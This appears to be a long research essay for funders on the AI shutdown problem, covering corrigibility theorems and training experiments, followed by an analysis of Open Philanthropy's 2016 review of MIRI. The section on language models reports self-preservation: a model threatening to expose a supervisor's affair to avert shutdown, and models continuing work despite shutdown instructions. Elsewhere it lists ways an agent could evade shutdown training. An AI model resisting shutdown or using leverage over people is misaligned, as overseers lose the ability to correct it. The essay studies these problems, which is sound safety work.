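The obvious design uses U_N while the button is unpressed and gives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down after a press. The paper's first two theorems show that the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent the press if *c* is too low, and to cause it if *c* is too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but its normal work is then worth only 9. It will lower the chance if *c* is below 7.75 and raise it if *c* is above 10.25. As the sacrifice needed to interfere shrinks towards zero, the range of *c* for which the agent doesn't interfere shrinks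 to the single value 10.

### Utility indifference

Nobody can set *c* correctly in advance, because the value of staying on changes while the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a method called utility indifference from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*. It adjusts the reward for shutting down so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button:

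U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down, and E[ · ] is an expected value. The first part of f compensates the agent for everything it expected to achieve by staying on, and the second cancels what it expects to get from U_S. The agent therefore will not sacrifice any of its work to change the chance that the button is pressed. It also shuts down after a press, because by then f is fixed and only U_S depends on what the agent does next.

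But the expected utility of any first action is now E[U_N | no press, a], so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command would take a little time, so the agent doesn't do it. Even if U_S penalises runaway machinery by a million points, f rises by the same amount and cancels the penalty.

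The second failure is that the agent may arrange to be shut down after bad news. Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Simply watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that its programmers would press the button.

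Soares and colleagues proved that one formula fails. They did not prove that corrigibility is impossible, though people sometimes cite this paper as if they had. They wrote that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, but thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the building site is harder. Making machinery obedient takes extra resources, and an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will never spend them. Property 5, read this strictly, is therefore incompatible with property 4. A designer could weaken property 5 and let the agent spend some resources on keeping its creations obedient, but would then have to say how much. Without a limit, the agent might spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. Armstrong's own version avoids the failure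 on the building site, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved results for a wider class of agents, which need not maximise a utility function. He stated every condition explicitly so that designers could examine them one at a time.

His First Theorem concerns a moment when an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

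- **Option Set Independence.** Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to judge its options now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** It does not mind if probability moves between prospects that it finds equally good.
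- **Transitivity.** If it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Better Chances.** It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the future it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers the future it expects afterward.

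In the proof, Backward Induction lets the agent treat each of its three options as a gamble between a future where the button is pressed and one where it isn't. The two indifference conditions imply that an unpressed future is equally good whether or not the agent interfered to get it, and likewise for a pressed one, so the gambles differ only in their odds. If the chance of a press is 10% when the agent tries to prevent it, 50% when it leaves the button alone and 90% when it tries to cause it, then by Better Chances an agent that wants to stay on prefers to prevent the press. The proof uses Transitivity to link these comparisons.

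An agent could avoid this theorem's conclusion by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why that is difficult for a useful agent. It adds the condition of **Completeness**, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. People often violate this condition. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Tokyo, and still be unable to rank them if the Paris job paid an extra €100 a year. If they had found the two jobs exactly equal, the extra money would have made them prefer Paris. Thornley calls this inability to rank two options a preferential gap.

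Given Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, an agent with no preference between X and Y must value them equally, so it prefers any improved version of X to Y. Thornley's example is an agent that can have a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. Each short life can then tie with at most one long life, so at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. By the First Theorem, the agent has a reason to interfere with the button whenever such a preference is at stake.

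But interference usually requires time and energy, which the Third Theorem takes into account. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. Under these assumptions, whenever the agent is patient enough to accept less now for more later, it is also willing to give up something early, either to avoid shutdown or to cause it.

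Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than 50 at the first and none at the second. Suppose also that it is indifferent between being switched off for the second step and staying on but discovering nothing. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 at the second. A more patient agent would give up more.

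Only the First Theorem needs a fairly long proof, and even its central idea is simple. Readers who share Yudkowsky's view of simple cores won't count this against the theorems. The theorems are also more limited than a summary might suggest. They don't establish how often an agent will have an effective way to interfere, and the third is about what the agent would be willing to give up to do so. Thornley therefore writes only that useful agents will "often" interfere.

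### Which condition to give up

Thornley points out that our confidence that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone should not exceed our confidence that it violates at least one of the conditions. A developer who is only 70% sure of a violation should not be 90% sure that the agent will leave the button alone. Which condition the agent should violate is therefore a practical question, and Thornley goes through the candidates.

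| Condition to drop | How a designer might drop it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction or Better Chances | No sensible proposal | The agent cannot think one step ahead, or cannot handle risk sensibly. |
| Option Set Independence | Utility indifference | The agent has the failures found in 2015. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Train the agent to dislike interfering | Nobody can confirm that the dislike is general and strong enough. |
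| Patience | Train with rewards that favour quick results | The agent becomes less useful as it becomes safer. |
| Completeness | Train the agent to have no preference between lives of different lengths | The agent may pass up benefits that take longer to achieve. |

The most natural idea is to train the agent to be averse to interference, by penalising it whenever it blocks someone's way to the shutdown button. But the agent could also hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against shutdown, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to help. It might learn to avoid only the methods that the developer thought of. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thornley concludes that this training can be at most part of a solution. He found no condition that was clearly both feasible to drop and sufficient to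 keep the agent safe, and decided to look more closely at Completeness.

### Training agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes training agents that have many preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Researchers working on the proposal define preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley has since proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent never makes a sacrifice merely to shift probability between an earlier and a later shutdown. It behaves roughly like someone who gets on with their work, certain that nothing they do will affect when they die.

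*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on very simple agents in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves from square to square. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the behaviour carries over to maps and tasks the agents have not seen. In a typical map, the agent shuts down after a few moves unless it steps on a button that delays shutdown. It can reach a coin worth 2 without stepping on the button, but it has time to reach a coin worth 4 only if it delays shutdown.

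The training method makes an agent run through the same map many times without remembering its earlier choices. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one first. In the second run, another short life multiplies its reward by about 0.95, while a long life multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent with a memory would alternate, but one without a memory can only randomise. Thornley and his co-authors proved that any policy with the highest expected reward under this scheme has two properties. It chooses between the lengths with equal probability, and it collects as much as possible given each length.

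The experiments measure each property separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins or points that the agent gets, given the length it chose. The table compares ordinary training with the new method on unseen maps and tasks. PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the other four systems are language models.

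| System | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

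The gridworld agents trained on 976 maps and were tested on 200 others. Those that learned to randomise were also 11% and 17% more useful, which the researchers had not expected. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising reduced overfitting. The neutrality scores are well above zero but below the theorem's ideal. A model that chose one length 70% of the time on every task would score 0.88, and one that chose it 83% of the time would score 0.65.

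The language models read descriptions of office tasks, such as analysing a dataset, and chose both when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. A further test, closer to Thornley's theory, measured whether they would accept lower scores to influence when they shut down. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the score by 2 points in both cases. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent declines because its work would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. Compared with ordinary training, the new training lowered the share of answers that accepted such trades by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where the trades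 brought little benefit. Since the theory describes an agent that never accepts them, a funder should also look at how often the trained models still do.

These figures come from a correction to the April 2026 version, which reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model. According to an update of 7 October 2026 to the online summary, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier results. The researchers repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. The correction did not affect the theorem about optimal policies, but it made the evidence that real training gets close to the theorem's ideal weaker and more trustworthy.

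In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents give up too much value. In the map with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. Both count as perfectly useful, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. As Thorstad says, the loss in coin value has no upper limit, although with two possible lengths it is never more than half of what the better length offers.

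Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They adopted it because an agent that reliably chose the longer life would have the preference they want to remove. The drawback also arises only where the agent controls its own shutdown time. If a company let its staff decide when a task deserves more time, a neutral agent would lose little, but it would lose much more on long assignments that it had to manage alone.

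This history is better evidence of a productive agenda than the three theorems were in 2024, whether or not the proposal succeeds, because a list of conditions led to a design, a reward function and an experiment that could have failed.

### Thorstad's doubts about the diagnosis

Thorstad also questions whether the First Theorem gives us reason to fear a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone objects. In the theorem's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down, so Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human can make the request.

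A request might change the agent's beliefs. Suppose shutting down is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 10 but has a one in a thousand chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of carrying on is then about 9. If an urgent request raises the chance of disaster to 5%, the expected value falls to about −40, and the agent prefers to shut down. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about its own shutdown. That is a failure under Thornley's definition, but Thorstad does not count it as one. An agent that values human wishes for their own sake might also care whether it ignored a request, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

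Thorstad is right that the theorem alone does not show that dangerous agents would resist urgent requests. That conclusion also requires assuming that the agents hardly care about human wishes or badly misunderstand them. But Thornley is worried about assurance, and nobody can yet inspect an agent and confirm that it respects such requests in every situation that matters. The example of an obedient dog does not address that problem.

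Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who built on the work on retargetability described earlier. They considered an agent in a situation outside its training and assumed, roughly, that it was equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour during training. For every such function that favours shutting down, swapping two rewards gives one that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With enough alternatives to shutting down, the probability of shutdown can be made arbitrarily small. This improves on counting all permutations, because training now rules out some reward functions. But the theorem still assumes that the agent learns nothing from training about unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely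 to steal an albino one. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but this is a claim about training data that the theorem does not establish.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, formalizes the idea that a request carries information. In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who either permits the action or switches the robot off. They proved that the robot has a positive incentive to defer if it is uncertain about what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational.

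Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect human would permit the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

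If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. At higher error rates, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

The same calculation works for other degrees of confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, deferring beats acting by 10 × (1 − p − e). The robot therefore defers only while the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 95% confident will override a human who errs 6% of the time. The theorem is correct, but the safety it offers depends on the human's error rate and the robot's confidence, and a more capable robot will usually be more confident.

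*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance this requires. A robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is inefficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a proof that a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, though the arithmetic above shows that uncertainty is not always enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach to the shutdown problem by adding the option to defer for a robot that can block or cause its own shutdown. The title suggests that the paper gives up Completeness, as Thornley does.

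The researcher Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that a programming mistake can break one of the game's assumptions, which is that the robot's model of human wishes includes the truth and gives it a reasonable probability. Suppose such a mistake makes the robot 99% sure that a harmful action is good, and the robot believes that the human errs 10% of the time. When the human orders it to stop, it correctly infers from these beliefs that the action has only about an 8% chance of being bad, so it treats the order as a human error. With the original figure of 60%, the same reasoning would have put that chance at about 86%.

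Soares and colleagues had raised an early form of this objection. They imagined a robot told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but uncertain about what produces it. The robot would be keen to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. A corrigible system has to accept correction precisely when its designers have made a mistake, so the assumption of a correct model is likely to fail when the guarantee matters most. In the later *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt count a shutdown problem as solved only if the human's own expected utility is not negative, and count the system as off only if any agents it has built are off too. They therefore judge the outcome by what the human values, even if the robot's model is wrong.

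### Guarantees for agents that learn

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) seeks a guarantee that holds even when learning is imperfect. His first theorem proves exact corrigibility for a single round of an off-switch game in which the players see only part of the situation. His third extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, the case in which utility indifference failed. The agent has separately learned components, or heads, that estimate different values. If each head has a mean squared error of at most ε and the agent's planning falls short of optimal by at most ε, the probability that the agent violates any of the safety criteria stays below a bound.

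This replaces the assumption of a perfect model with one that engineers can try to test by measurement. But mean squared error is an average, so it can hide rare failures. A head that is right in 99% of situations and off by 1 in the rest has a mean squared error of 0.01. If the 1% consists of unusual emergencies that were missing from the data, a developer might measure an even lower error and never notice the failures. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk lies in the coverage of the data and the quality of the evaluation. The funder therefore needs to know whether anyone can measure the error in the situations where people would want to shut the agent down.

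In another 2025 paper, Nayebi proved a different kind of impossibility result. He summarises it as showing that alignment meets inherent complexity barriers if the set of objectives grows too large, even if the agents have unlimited computing power and need to agree only approximately and with high probability. A designer who accepts the theorem can settle for a small set of objectives, as Nayebi does with his safety values. But these values leave out most of what people care about, so the agent may remain correctable while doing its ordinary work badly.

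### Shutdown resistance in language models

In Thornley's theorems, an agent interferes with its button because it prefers the future in which it stays on. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models resist shutdown, but they disagree about why models do so. In one experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

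The most comprehensive study, according to Thorstad, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate was 67% with a clearer version of the instruction, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

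Schlatter and colleagues conclude that some leading models can resist shutdown and that this resistance can be hard to remove. Thorstad replies that the evidence comes from a single study of one task in which no serious harm was possible, and that the persistent problem was largely confined to one model. He also finds the initial result unsurprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

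Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether the models resisted shutdown because conflicting instructions confused them. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the developers were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that.

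## Organising an expert review: Open Philanthropy and MIRI in 2016

A funder that cannot judge a theorem has to consult people who can, and what it learns depends on whom it chooses, what it shows them and what it asks them. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is a good case to study because much of it is public, including nine written reviews, MIRI's predictions about them and MIRI's replies to them.

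### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. All five came from its work on highly reliable agent designs, and four were about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy chose this period to favour newer staff and to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, because he was one of the four technical advisers who would judge the work. The others were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

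| Result | External reviews | Internal reviews | Public reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The unbounded-delays paper | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student, although the reviews add up to seven. The HOL paper had only one external review because few people had the right background. The advisers wrote all the internal reviews except one of the two on logical induction, which was by Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk.

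The external reviewers did not assess logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work, but had not written it up, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the funder was looking for reviewers. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation instead.

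Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, especially how it could make AI safer, and often talked with MIRI's staff. Finally, he and the advisers met for a day with Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

A selection that favours newer staff is a poor guide to what the most experienced researchers can do. Soares had also drawn up the list differently, counting *Inductive Coherence* and the unbounded-delays paper as a single result because he was interested in the relationship between them. His list included a paper on the grain of truth problem, which asks when players in a game can all give some probability to what the others will do. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good external review, higher than any of the four papers sent out for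 review, but it was not among the final five.

### What the questions could detect

The external questionnaire covered novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity. Its most useful question was how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. Open Philanthropy suggested giving an estimate such as a month's work for a graduate student or six months' work for one of a few people in the field. Such estimates are easier to compare than adjectives. But reviewers had to imagine someone who was already "working on these questions", so their estimates leave out the time it takes to think of the question, which may be most of the work.

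The external reviewers judged the work's significance only against MIRI's aim of understanding how agents can reason well when they cannot work out everything their beliefs imply. Open Philanthropy did not ask them the broader question of whether the work would reduce risks from AI. This was sensible, since a specialist in online learning may have no special knowledge of which AI systems companies will build.

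The advisers answered a different set of questions:

- Is the obstacle that MIRI hopes to overcome real and important?
- If it is real, how much do the results do to overcome it?
- How is the work most likely to turn out relevant to the safety of future machine learning systems, and how is it most likely to turn out irrelevant?
- How promising is it compared with other approaches to safe AI?

Asking about the obstacle and the results separately is useful because a reviewer who doubts that a problem exists may give little credit for solving it. One adviser was sceptical that practical AI systems would face the problem in the HOL paper, but called the paper a meaningful step forward if they did. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought that faulty reasoning in an AI system could be extremely dangerous but was an unlikely way for a system to become unsafe, and that the paper did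 little to prevent it. If the funder had asked only for an overall score, it might have seen two lukewarm reviews and missed that the HOL team needed a better problem, while the *Inductive Coherence* team needed a better result.

A funder that asks reviewers how work might prove irrelevant makes them name assumptions, which it can then check every few years. The adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* would probably be irrelevant if most safety problems arose outside reasoning, or if AI systems had limited computing power and relied on rough rules. It might matter if future systems were radically different from those deep reinforcement learning was likely to produce, or if their computing power was nearly infinite. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

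The advisers also had to explain how MIRI thought its research related to AI risk, and some of them had to guess. The reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* found no direct explanation in the paper or in MIRI's blog post. The reviewer of the unbounded-delays paper speculated that MIRI expected agents to rewrite themselves to fit a good theory of reasoning, and wanted to start with agents that already fitted it. Soares replied that this was plausible but not high on his list of concerns. His main reason for the research, which the reviewer had mentioned elsewhere, was that AI built on well-understood principles is likely to be safer. The advisers were therefore partly judging arguments they had made up themselves. Applicants should explain why their research is relevant, in a page if possible, so that reviewers can criticise that explanation instead.

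### The case against *Inductive Coherence*

Scott Garrabrant, Benja Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares first called this paper *Uniform Coherence*. It concerns the probability a reasoner should give a mathematical statement before proving or refuting it. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the usual rules. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their separate probabilities. No program can calculate coherent probabilities for every statement of arithmetic, so the paper deals with programs that approach them in stages. At stage *n*, the program gives a statement *f* the provisional probability M(n, f), which converges as *n* grows.

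The paper also sets a requirement for sequences of statements in which each implies the next, such as "some even number between 2 and 10ⁿ is not the sum of two primes" for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probability that the program assigns to the *n*th statement at stage *n* must approach a limit. The main results are this definition, a few of its consequences and an algorithm that satisfies it.

One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct and the writing was clear, but did not find the results particularly interesting. The reviewer saw no reason to care about such sequences, since real decision-makers do not obviously satisfy the requirement and it was unclear why meeting it would help them. The reviewer also asked what the final probability would mean for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and saw no obvious way to include what a decision-maker already believes.

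The algorithm is also extremely slow, with a running time double-exponential in *n*. If stage *n* took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about four seconds for stage 5 and nearly 600 years for stage 6. The reviewer guessed that any other algorithm with this property would be similarly slow. Soares counted an algorithm as progress even if it was too slow to use.

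The lack of any guarantee before the limit is a more serious problem than slowness. A decision-maker has to stop at some stage, and the reviewer suspected that no program can compute how close a provisional probability is to its final value. A statement might have a probability of 0.9 at stage 5 and end up at 0. Open Philanthropy's adviser pointed out that this matters for safety, because a system can satisfy the definition and still be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computing time would correct it. A system that misses some patterns, by contrast, could be safe if it is suitably unsure about what it cannot prove.

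Soares agreed that the perfect is the enemy of the good, and described the research as using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in our understanding of reasoning. He also agreed that the kind of research the adviser preferred was worthwhile, such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to be too optimistic. But he expected other researchers to do such work anyway, so he thought MIRI could add more elsewhere. This reasonably explains why MIRI chose the problem, but it gives no reason to trust the algorithm's probabilities at a stage that a computer could reach.

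He had a better answer for the other external reviewer, who was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples where this algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. Soares agreed that the paper should have included some, and gave one. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction, and two earlier methods treat these as independent. If each had, say, a 99% chance of being true, the chance that a thousand of them were all true would be about 0.004%, and the chance that infinitely many were all true would be zero. A reasoner that gives the axioms zero probability cannot update on them to work out what else is likely. The new algorithm gives them a positive probability. This example explains the contribution much more clearly than a definition about sequences does, and including it in the paper would have helped the reviewers.

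The adviser expected few deep insights from the paper, but found it more interesting that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile the two. *Inductive Coherence* requires probabilities to respect logical relationships, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another add up to at most 1, even if nobody knows which is true. The unbounded-delays paper requires probabilities to respect observed patterns. After seeing many digits of π, for example, a reasoner should think a much later digit is as likely to be 5 as 3. Soares said it was surprising that the simplest methods for achieving each goal seemed incompatible.

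When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it explained that the two papers had led directly to logical induction. The adviser had therefore noticed the most promising part of the work, but the questionnaire covered one paper at a time, and this observation counted for little in it.

### Why the HOL paper did better

The external reviewer of the HOL paper found it exceptionally well written. The reviewer considered the results an important milestone towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves, and thought further support was likely to be valuable. The project had required some real conceptual leaps and few people had the skills to attempt it, but the reviewer guessed that the authors had needed less than a year of combined work.

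The difference between the two papers is hard to measure because one reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* left the question about its difficulty blank and the other could not judge. The HOL paper also had the advantage of belonging to an established field, whose members already knew which problems were hard. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of nobody doing anything quite like it, and was working on a related problem that seemed more interesting. Both advisers also praised the HOL paper, but neither felt well qualified to judge its technical merit.

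The praise did not make the HOL paper a much better candidate for safety funding. One adviser rated it fairly typical of proposed safety research, and the other thought it less promising than usual. The adviser's rating of *Inductive Coherence* was at most slightly lower, between not especially relevant and less promising than usual.

### Soares's predictions

Before the reviews, Beckstead asked Soares how likely reviewers were to call each paper good, bad or "meh", or to say that they did not know what it was. The table compares his answers, which Soares warned he had not thought hard about, with what the external reviewers wrote.

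| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| The unbounded-delays paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews, one of which found a gap in the proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed opinions, according to Open Philanthropy |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |

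He did best at predicting complaints. He expected most reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence* well written and correct, but to be unsure how it related to the problem or what its applications were. He also expected complaints that the unbounded-delays paper ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and an external reviewer and an adviser both made that complaint.

His predictions about the HOL paper were much worse. He gave a good review only a 10% chance and expected a few people to dismiss the project as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. The reviewer began by explaining why those theorems did not rule it out. He did not expect serious technical flaws, though he thought some reviewers might believe they had found one, especially in the HOL paper. The gap they found was in the proof for the unbounded-delays paper.

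MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and mostly in line with these predictions. That description is fair for the complaints, but it overstates how well the predictions held for the HOL paper and the proof.

Nobody can score the predictions exactly, because the published reviews do not use Beckstead's categories. For example, "not extremely impressed" could mean meh or bad. Soares also gave a 45% chance that the advisers would call *Inductive Coherence* good as progress on MIRI's own agenda and a 20% chance that they would call it good as progress on AI risk, but the published questionnaire did not include these two ratings. He gave a 70% chance that Christiano would see the two logical uncertainty papers together as real progress, but the published reviews are anonymous and each covers one paper. The reviews of *Optimal Predictors* are not public, and Soares made no numerical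 prediction about logical induction.

MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, an unfavourable review is only weak evidence that it hadn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made substantial progress and 90% of the time if it had not. A funder who started at even odds would lower the probability of substantial progress only to 47% after an unfavourable review, but raise it to 67% after a favourable one.

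A funder should not simply accept such a warning, since a group with nothing to show could say the same. Dewey's 100 hours were a partial test. If lack of discussion was the main problem, far more discussion should have made the case clearer, yet Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced after a great deal of effort. But Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. This fits MIRI's explanation, though people may also spend years on a topic because they started out optimistic about it. Dewey's experience seems the stronger evidence, because he could study the research without being sympathetic to it.

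### The "unsupervised graduate student"

In the best-known line of the review, Open Philanthropy reported the advisers' view that the total MIRI output they had reviewed was comparable to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

Some people who donated to MIRI that year thought this was unfair. They wanted more credit given for framing problems, and they thought quick progress was easier in an established field than in a new one. A supervisor in an established field can tell a student which problems are open and which methods usually work, but MIRI was trying to create a field in which few people could do this.

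The advisers' comparison also covered only a handful of results that favoured newer staff, not MIRI's total output. One or two years of a student's work would be a terrible return on the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015, but the comparison does not measure that return. It is unclear whether the advisers' estimate included logical induction, which most of them had not reviewed. The comparison also fits the HOL paper badly, since its external reviewer thought that the world's universities could train only a few PhD students a year with the necessary skills.

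One to three years is a believable estimate of the technical work. The HOL paper took up to a year by its reviewer's estimate, and the unbounded-delays paper would have taken an expert a month or two to write up correctly. The comparison is much less useful for judging the value of the research, because asking a good question can be more valuable than spending several years producing competent answers.

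### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had reservations about the research. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some of them thought versions of the research could still have significant value if pursued effectively.

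Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000, which it felt would signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. One can separate its theorem-related reasons from the others by asking which would have remained if MIRI had proved nothing in the previous 18 months.

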